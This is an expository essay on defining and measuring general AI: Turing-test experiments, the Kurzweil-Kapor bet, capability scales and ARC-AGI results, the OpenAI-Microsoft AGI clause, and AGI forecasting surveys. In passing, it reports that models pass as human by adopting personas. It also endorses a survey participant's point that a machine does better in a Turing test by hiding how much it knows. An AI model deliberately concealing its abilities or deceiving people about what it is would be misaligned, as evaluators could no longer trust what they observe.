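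The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges were also answering other people's questions and asked only five or so of their own. With so few judges, the result is compatible with people being right anywhere from about 35% to 67% of the time. The model also got a hint about the length of the human's answer and matched that length.

In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a human, but only 2 of those verdicts were correct. In most of the others, the slang came from the model. Language had been the best clue in earlier games of this kind between people, in which outsiders tried to pass as members of a group. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

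People seem to be a little better at judging group conversations, which give them more evidence. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people real discussions among several users and imitations by language models, and they identified the real ones 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to identify.

In the hardest version of the test so far, a machine tries to pass as one particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one team member's private messages and had 20 of that person's friends and colleagues act as judges. The judges chose the system over a friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be luck. The rules made the test easier for the machine, since everyone had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof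 of a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues discouraged questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because they would make the game trivial.

All these tests used typed text, so they don't show whether a machine could pass by voice. None used expert judges, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. In their own experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were no better than other judges at identifying the machine.

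### A bet for 2029

A stricter test has existed on paper since 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

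*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on. Three judges each interview the machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three people. A session consists of at least three such trials. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, each interview would contain about 176 messages, twenty-two times as many as in their five-minute games.

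Kapor expected machines to fail because they don't understand subtle human experiences and emotions. The evidence has mostly gone against him. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, but in the three-party games such questions were among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, gives Kapor some support. The model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Two hours would give judges time to find such gaps.

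The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not claim victory when Goostman appeared. He found the program lacking, posted a transcript and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported that he still predicted a real pass in 2029.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the test in Kurzweil's bet before 2030. Barnett (2020) had opened the question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* were less confident, and the price implied a 60% chance. That market pays out only if the foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so somebody must also organise and judge the whole test in time.

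### Did the standard move?

Some people conclude that critics raised the goal after machines met it, an example of the AI effect. They have a point, since GPT-4.5 far exceeded Turing's forecast and drew little public reaction.

But some demands for a harder test are old. Kapor and Kurzweil settled on two-hour interviews in 2002, when no program could pass as human for five minutes with a competent judge. Shieber and French had published their objections even earlier. Critics who repeat those demands now are not moving the goalposts. The philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport adds in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only many tests that resemble it. He thinks people should ask whether a system has consistently passed many such tests with many judges.

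Holding the 2002 test would help settle this. If a machine passed, and people who had accepted the rules then asked for something else without saying what the machine lacked, they would have moved the standard. If the models that win at fifteen minutes lost at two hours, it would mean the short games were an easier version of the test.

### Humanlike or intelligent

Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human. Their figures support this. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, and a paragraph about slang is unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. Judges were also often right when they picked the witness who knew less as the human. Segersven and Henttonen likewise treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social group, which depends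 on the judges as well as the machine.

Jones and Bergen nevertheless deny that simple tricks can explain a pass, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This doesn't quite follow, because if judges decide by spelling and slang, a machine can beat real people by getting those right, as happened with the Finnish judges. A pass still requires fluent, sensible and relevant answers, but beyond that the score depends heavily on style.

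Giving models of very different ability the same persona would help show whether the test measures intelligence. If scores rose steadily with ability, the test would be detecting some intelligence, whereas nearly equal scores would favour the view that it doesn't measure intelligence. The existing results are mixed. GPT-4.5 did much better than LLaMa in the five-minute games, but GPT-5, a much more capable model, did barely better than LLaMa in the fifteen-minute ones.

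### Being taken for intelligent

Rapaport is more interested in whether people take a machine to be intelligent than in whether it is. He compares the person judging the machine to a judge on a televised cooking contest, whose verdict depends on her own taste as well as on the dish. Like Proudfoot, he treats intelligence as partly a matter of how the observer responds.

Rapaport borrows a distinction from Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users chat, notice nothing wrong and treat the machine as intelligent. Experts probe for the abilities they think intelligence requires, and find some missing. Rapaport says language models have passed with the first kind of judge but not, in general, with the second. He also thinks people act as judges without knowing it. Someone who accepts the AI-written summary at the top of Google's results has treated it as equal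 to a knowledgeable person's answer.

Rapaport concludes that whether a machine passes a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral questions about taking its output at face value, because people already do so. Jones and Bergen think passing matters more socially. They see the test as a measure of whether a machine can replace a person without anyone noticing, and they worry that such "counterfeit people", as Dennett called them, might devalue real human contact as forged money devalues real money.

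Researchers could test these positions by giving people the same advice from a machine and telling only half of them where it came from. If both groups relied on it equally, passing as human would matter little, as Rapaport holds. If those who were told were much more careful, a machine's ability to hide what it is would matter a great deal.

### The claim in *Nature*

In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues base the case for general intelligence on more than conversation. Most of their argument defends the word "general" against demands they think no human could meet. As Johnson reports, they point out that no person knows everything or can do every cognitive task. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. They say it doesn't require goals of one's own either, because the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a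 system that always answers correctly but only when asked, would be intelligent.

Philosophers responded in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then call it a bias to expect a general intelligence to do the ones that involve controlling a body. Tim Maudlin repeated the look-up table argument, but he also made one that doesn't depend on an impossible machine. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, knowing that a human brain produced an answer is part of the evidence that intelligence produced it.

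Vannacci (2026) takes this further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. He argues that nobody has another explanation for people's intelligent behaviour, whereas the known mechanism of language models, predicting the next piece of text, already explains theirs. In his view, evidence of general intelligence would have to be behaviour that this mechanism can't explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism explains whatever it does. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists could fully explain the brain. Maudlin claims only that the same behaviour is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine.

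An easier reply to test comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who say in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence has always meant coping with new situations, and that high scores on known tests don't show this. They cite Goostman as proof that a machine can pass a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Goostman is a poor comparison with GPT-4.5, which won against real people in controlled experiments, but their other examples are better. People and language models often agreed when researchers asked them to rate the reliability of news sources. Where the evidence was thin, though, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers even when the question mentioned the uncertainty. In medical tests, models stayed accurate after researchers removed information the models should have needed, yet became unstable after minor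 changes to the questions.

Chen and colleagues also treat flexible competence as the mark of general intelligence, so the two sides disagree about whether the models have that competence, as well as about what "general intelligence" means. Researchers could test for it by taking tasks that the best models and ordinary people both do well, changing the circumstances in ways neither has seen, and measuring how far each group's performance drops. A similar drop for both would support Chen and colleagues, while a much steeper drop for the models would support Quattrociocchi and colleagues, however well the models converse.

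## Levels and scores for whole systems

Chen and colleagues and their critics considered mostly the same achievements but reached opposite conclusions, partly because neither side had a rule for combining those achievements into an overall judgment. Anyone grading a whole system needs such a rule, which must specify which abilities count, which people the machine is compared with, and whether excellence in one area makes up for incompetence in another. Since 2023 several groups have proposed such rules, most of which include stages below the final goal.

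### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system separately on depth (how well it does a task compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks it does that well). A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, as quoted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The table gives the six levels of depth, with percentiles as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

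| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
| 1 | Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's translations are judged against those of human translators. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most tasks. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what people usually mean by AGI.

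A system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, so it can qualify with a lower average than a system that doesn't. Suppose testers agree on a hundred tasks. One system is at the 95th percentile on 45 of them and the 30th on the other 55. Its average percentile is 59, but it isn't Competent because it reaches the 50th on only 45 tasks. A second system is at the 55th percentile on 51 tasks and can't do the other 49 at all. It is Competent with an average of 28. The result also depends on which hundred tasks the testers choose, and Morris and colleagues did not fix a list.

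They placed the chatbots of 2023, such as ChatGPT, at Emerging AGI, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* puts systems from about 2024 at the same level. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the 2023 rating as "Competent" narrow AI, short of any level of AGI. The two accounts probably differ because the chatbots were already competent at a few tasks, such as short essays, but only emerging at most others. Even a reader who knows the levels can misplace a system with such uneven abilities.

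### Conversation as the first step

OpenAI showed staff its own five-level scale in July 2024, according to Bloomberg. The levels are chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can help with invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation. Managers told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second.

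Conversation, which was Turing's whole test, is the easiest stage on this scale. The order matches how language models developed, since they could talk fluently years before anyone could trust them with tasks such as canceling a flight.

The scale has no rule for deciding when a system has reached a level. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) criticizes laboratories' ladders in general as "descriptive, not operational". GPT-4o could already change airline bookings in 2024, so in one sense it was an agent, but it completed only about a third of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The scale doesn't specify what success rate is enough.

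AI also doesn't have to reach the levels in order. It has already helped to prove new mathematical results, which surely counts as aiding invention, while agents built on the best models still fail at everyday errands. Someone who hears that a company has reached level four might wrongly assume that it has completed level three.

### Adding up ten abilities

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed scoring AI systems with a percentage instead of a level. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical research into which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop that theory.

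The list has ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points and divided into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One common-sense question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Long-term memory storage includes retelling a story or film later, and remembering a user's correction and applying it unprompted. Testers can write suitable questions or use the best existing tests, so the definition doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions that developers could train on.

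| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score is a weighted sum, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*a*₁₀, where each *a* is the fraction of full marks earned on one ability and each *w* is that ability's weight. The weights add up to 100. Hendrycks and his co-authors weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, so every weight is 10 and GPT-5 scores 10 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3), or 57. Equal weights are reasonable, but other choices are defensible too. Someone hiring for a desk job might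 care most about the first four abilities, and someone choosing a long-term assistant might care most about memory.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each ability, as published | 27% | 57% |
| 20 each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning; the other six share 20 | 39% | 79% |
| 20 each for working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval; the other seven share 40 | 24% | 44% |
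| Vision, hearing and speed left out; the other seven count equally | 34% | 63% |

Depending on the weights, the same test results could therefore put GPT-5 anywhere from less than halfway to nearly four fifths of the way to AGI. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well on all ten abilities, and a system with full marks everywhere scores 100% under any weights. The goal is thus better defined than the distance to it, which is roughly what Goertzel and Wigmore had said about AGI tests in general.

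Adding the marks also lets strengths offset weaknesses. A system with perfect marks on nine abilities and no capacity to store a new memory would score 90%, though it would forget every customer, colleague and instruction. Chojecki's scale, which covers ten different qualities such as autonomy, planning and the value of the work done, avoids this by using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the marks together, each raised to the power of its weight, so that an uneven system scores badly. If we apply that method to GPT-5's ten marks with equal weights, it scores zero, because its mark for memory storage is zero. Raising that mark from 0 to 1 point out of 10 would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 49%, but the ordinary sum only from 57% to 58%. The ten separate marks are more informative than either total, because the sum barely reflects the missing memory and the geometric mean of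 zero reflects nothing else.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), gives no total score. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting distraction. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The framework leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware. Leaving speed out of Hendrycks's score would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 60%.

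Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an independent party has checked. A large group of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The group should represent the population, except that everybody in it has finished secondary school. Finally, the testers would work out what percentage of the group the system beats on each faculty and draw a profile from the results.

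Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the median person on one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the group at everything, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

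The middle standard is harder than it sounds, because few people reach the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores are related, but even if every pair of faculties had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would pass, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A machine that failed might therefore still be as able overall as most of the people who beat it on some faculty.

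The paper profiles only imaginary systems and has no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests left large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many were public and so might have leaked into training data. They were working with academic researchers on new tests.

They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts of their products fit together. They admit that this makes the same model look more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

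### Learning something new

François Chollet argued in 2019 that most tests measure skill, which developers can increase by adding training data, and that skill does not imply a general ability to reason. A program that has played a hundred million games of chess may be worse at learning than a girl who picks up the rules in an afternoon, even though it beats her easily. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, therefore defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, just as efficiently.

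The foundation's tests use problems that are new to the system but easy for people. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

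ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the player's task as exploring the game and inferring its goal. The foundation measures efficiency by counting moves. It had about 500 members of the public play the games and set the standard for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. Because this leaves out anyone who gave up, the standard is slightly better than the typical player's performance.

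Machines have caught up on all three tests very quickly.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | – | 98.5%, by several companies' models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% by the winner of the 2025 competition | 91.25% by the winner of the 2026 competition; 95.8% by GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 | 100% by GPT-6.2 Astra with its own memory software |

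The company models' scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the spring figure comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The competition scores are lower because entrants had to work offline. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

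The calculator problem badly affected the ARC-AGI-3 results. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The gap persisted in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's software and 70.3% with the standard software, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard software, at 81.2%.

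The standard software is fairer for comparing companies' models, since it treats every model the same way. OpenAI's software is probably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it believes that a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions too.

"Efficiently" can also be read in more than one way. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on nearly every level, and about half as many as people on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more. But Astra was much more expensive than people. Its best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand attempts at a game, including their bonuses. Neither the move count nor the cost includes what Astra read and practised before it saw the games, which matters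 because Chollet's original complaint was about skill gained through training.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world doesn't. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard afterward. It does design each new test to target the remaining gap between machines and people, so the series should end when nobody can find a problem that ordinary people solve easily and machines don't. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not fit that pattern because, Faisal reports, it will require genuinely new ideas. If most people can't produce those on demand either, we will learn little from a machine's failure about whether it matches them.

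### One model, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to place on all these scales because OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when releasing it and published many scores. Business Standard reports that it completed 72.6% of the computer-use tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and 59.3% of the realistic office tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and automated 41.4% of the workflows in AutomationBench. OpenAI also announced a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

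| Scale | Where GPT-6 Astra stands | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging; Competent is plausible but unproven | Undecided |
| OpenAI's five levels | Agents, and arguably innovators | No: organisations are a level higher |
| Hendrycks's score | Probably between 57% and 100% | Undecided |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | No profile in the paper | Undecided |
| ARC Prize's definition | Better than the median player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 | No, according to ARC Prize |
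| OpenAI's charter | Strong on many tasks, weaker on whole workflows | Yes, in Brockman's personal view |

Nearly all the published scores are success rates, which don't show where a system falls on the Levels of AGI. A system that completes 59.3% of a set of office tasks could be better than most office workers or worse than nearly all of them, depending on how the workers would have done. To determine whether Astra is Competent, someone would have to give skilled people the same tasks over the same range of work. ARC-AGI-3 does compare systems with people, but only with ordinary members of the public on one kind of task.

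*A Definition of AGI* scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the range for Astra is an inference. If Astra is at least as good as GPT-5 at each of the ten abilities, it scores at least 57%. If it still cannot store lasting memories, it can't score more than 90%, however well it proves theorems. Testers could check whether it stores lasting memories without deciding what intelligence is.

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, but left it out of Astra's launch materials. The omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly, and even a high score on separate tasks wouldn't show that it could hold a job for months. But GDPval was the evidence most relevant to whether Astra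 met the charter's standard. OpenAI didn't formally claim that it did, though Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The verdicts differ for two reasons. ARC Prize and Brockman applied different standards to much the same results. In the undecided rows, the measurements would be missing even if everyone agreed on the standard.

### When the definition was worth money

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on when AGI arrived. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license what it called its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its largest investor, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), observes that two companies that rely on such a clause need something more concrete than the charter's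 definition.

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the largest total profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion, according to documents described by The Information. An accountant might be able to check that threshold, but it has little to do with generality. A program built for a single industry could meet it by being very profitable, and a generally intelligent system might not meet it if its owner gave it away.

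In October 2025 the companies gave the final say to an independent panel of experts. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on the panel.

| Right or payment | After the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its exclusive sale of access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service | Would end |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Would run to 2032 in any case, including models made after AGI |
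| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Would end, or lapse in 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Would end |

OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could be the judge. The announcement named no panel members and gave no definition for them to apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process had not changed.

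Two months later, on 27 April, they abandoned the idea. Under the new agreement, which Microsoft (2026) summarised, OpenAI keeps paying a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The summary mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. Brockman confirmed to reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

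The two companies had gone from a definition of AGI to a sum of money, then to a panel of judges, and finally to calendar dates, the only one of the four that left no room for dispute. In March, a formal declaration of AGI would have needed a panel's agreement and would then have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue. Because of the dates, a declaration would have cost neither company anything by September, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The blogger M. G. Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) that AGI has become a marketing term. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Altman himself, days before the launch, called it at best "an irrelevant marketing term".

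### The case against aiming at AGI

Some researchers think the term "AGI" causes problems well beyond contracts. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the whole field would choose better goals without it. The first of the six "traps" they identify is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Their table of definitions shows how widely the meanings vary. Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks's definition, has elsewhere defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Another definition in the table requires a machine to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, and a machine that met Marcus's standard could still be very far from meeting that one.

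Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a vague goal also encourages bad science, because almost any impressive result can pass for progress toward it. It makes a choice about what society should want look purely technical. Researchers end up pursuing whatever current incentives and fashions favour, which the paper compares to a lottery. They put off hard questions about what a system is for, assuming that a general system will answer them, and they exclude people from other disciplines and communities who might have chosen differently. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals at once and involving a wider group of people in setting them.

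Some of this is hard to dispute. Giving each ability a weight of 10 amounts to a judgement that hearing matters as much as reasoning. Benchmarks also create incentives. ARC Prize, which once advertised itself on its website as "The North Star to AGI", awarded nearly a million dollars in prizes in 2026, and more than 8,000 teams worked on its puzzles and games, some of which would presumably have worked on something else otherwise.

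But the same competition also counters part of this argument, because it suggests that a distant goal can lead to precise and varied work if someone turns it into a task. Its aim was AGI, but the task was specifically to solve a set of puzzles offline under fixed rules. The winners had to publish their methods. The entries included a model with only 76 million parameters that its developers trained from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the best private score a year earlier, although the two sets of puzzles differ.

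Defenders of the levels can make a similar reply. Morris and colleagues modelled their scale on the standard levels of driving automation, and, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves describe it, each level can have its own measurements, risks and way for people to work with the machine. A regulator could use these levels without believing that AI development has an end point. Burnell and colleagues add that as long as nobody can measure generality, people will keep overestimating and underestimating AI, and policymakers will have to act on those guesses. Dropping the term "general AI" would not stop companies from announcing that they had achieved it.

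I think the objection is a good argument against treating AGI as a single destination, but a much weaker one against measuring generality. Specific goals suit a system with a specific use. For example, a hospital that buys scheduling software should test whether it schedules operations properly. But a company that sells one assistant for every purpose can't list those purposes beforehand. To know how the assistant will behave when a customer asks for something new, its developers have to test it on tasks they did not prepare it for, whatever they call the result.

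## Using milestones to forecast general AI

Tests on unfamiliar tasks show how general a system is today, but not when a fully general one will arrive. Supporters of staged definitions hoped that people who disagree about the date for general AI could at least forecast earlier milestones and later find out who was right. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Twenty-one experts in 2009

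In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for researchers who work directly on general AI. They asked when machines would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human ability altogether. The median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

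GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, a quarter of the way from 2020 to 2040, so the typical participant gave a pass that early a chance of roughly one in five. Events with a one-in-five chance do happen, so the early pass doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. About a fifth of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should occur, but checking this takes many forecasts, and four milestones are too few.

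It also isn't clear whether the event forecast in 2009 has happened, because that depends on the length of the Turing test, which the survey's organisers specified only in conversation. When some participants asked which test was meant, the organisers told them to think of a one-hour version, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. Machines have passed tests of five and fifteen minutes, but the judges in the longer Finnish tests asked very few questions.

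Eleven of the participants were academics, six of them doctoral students, and one was a patent attorney. All but four did AI research. AI Impacts points out that people who choose to work on general AI are probably more optimistic about it than most. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll at another conference, where most of the researchers worked on kinds of AI other than general AI. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of them said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never.

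### Nobel prizes before small talk

Nobody at AGI-09 expected superhuman AI to come before the other three milestones, but participants disagreed about the order of those three. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) noted in *How long until human-level AI?*, the full account of the survey, that human development would suggest the Turing test first, since people learn to chat long before they can do Nobel-level science.

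Several participants expected the opposite. One thought the Nobel milestone would be easier because a machine in a Turing test would have to hide its mental superiority. Another thought both needed the same intelligence, but that a machine in the test "additionally needs to fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". A third said that people get bored, lose track of what they are doing and think about sex, and that nobody had a good reason to spend money on imitating these traits because they don't help with science. A fourth expected the third-grade milestone to come first, because better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

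The fourth participant was right. According to a list of AI milestones kept by the blogger maraoz, AI first passed a professional bar exam in 2023, with GPT-4. Models of about that time still couldn't tidy a desk as well as a six-year-old. Short conversations came next, in 2025, and outstanding research followed in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of computing each, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is clearly work of Nobel standard, although there is no Nobel prize for mathematics.

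The participants who expected AI to do great science before it could hold a convincing conversation were wrong if a five-minute conversation counts, but they may still be right if it has to last an hour, as the organisers had said.

The participants wrongly assumed that somebody would have to build human quirks into a machine, with considerable effort and for no good reason. Language models picked up the quirks from human writing while learning to predict it, and a paragraph of instructions was enough to bring them out. But the participants were right that a machine does better if it hides how much it knows.

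### Forecasters without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, give the best theoretical argument for milestones, although they were writing about forecasts of the final goal. Psychologists have found that experts judge well only when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets no feedback for thirty years. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommended interim predictions, which let a forecaster build a track record.

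Armstrong and Sotala also examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it. They found some support for another popular suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

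Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction, where one entry was "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

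| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

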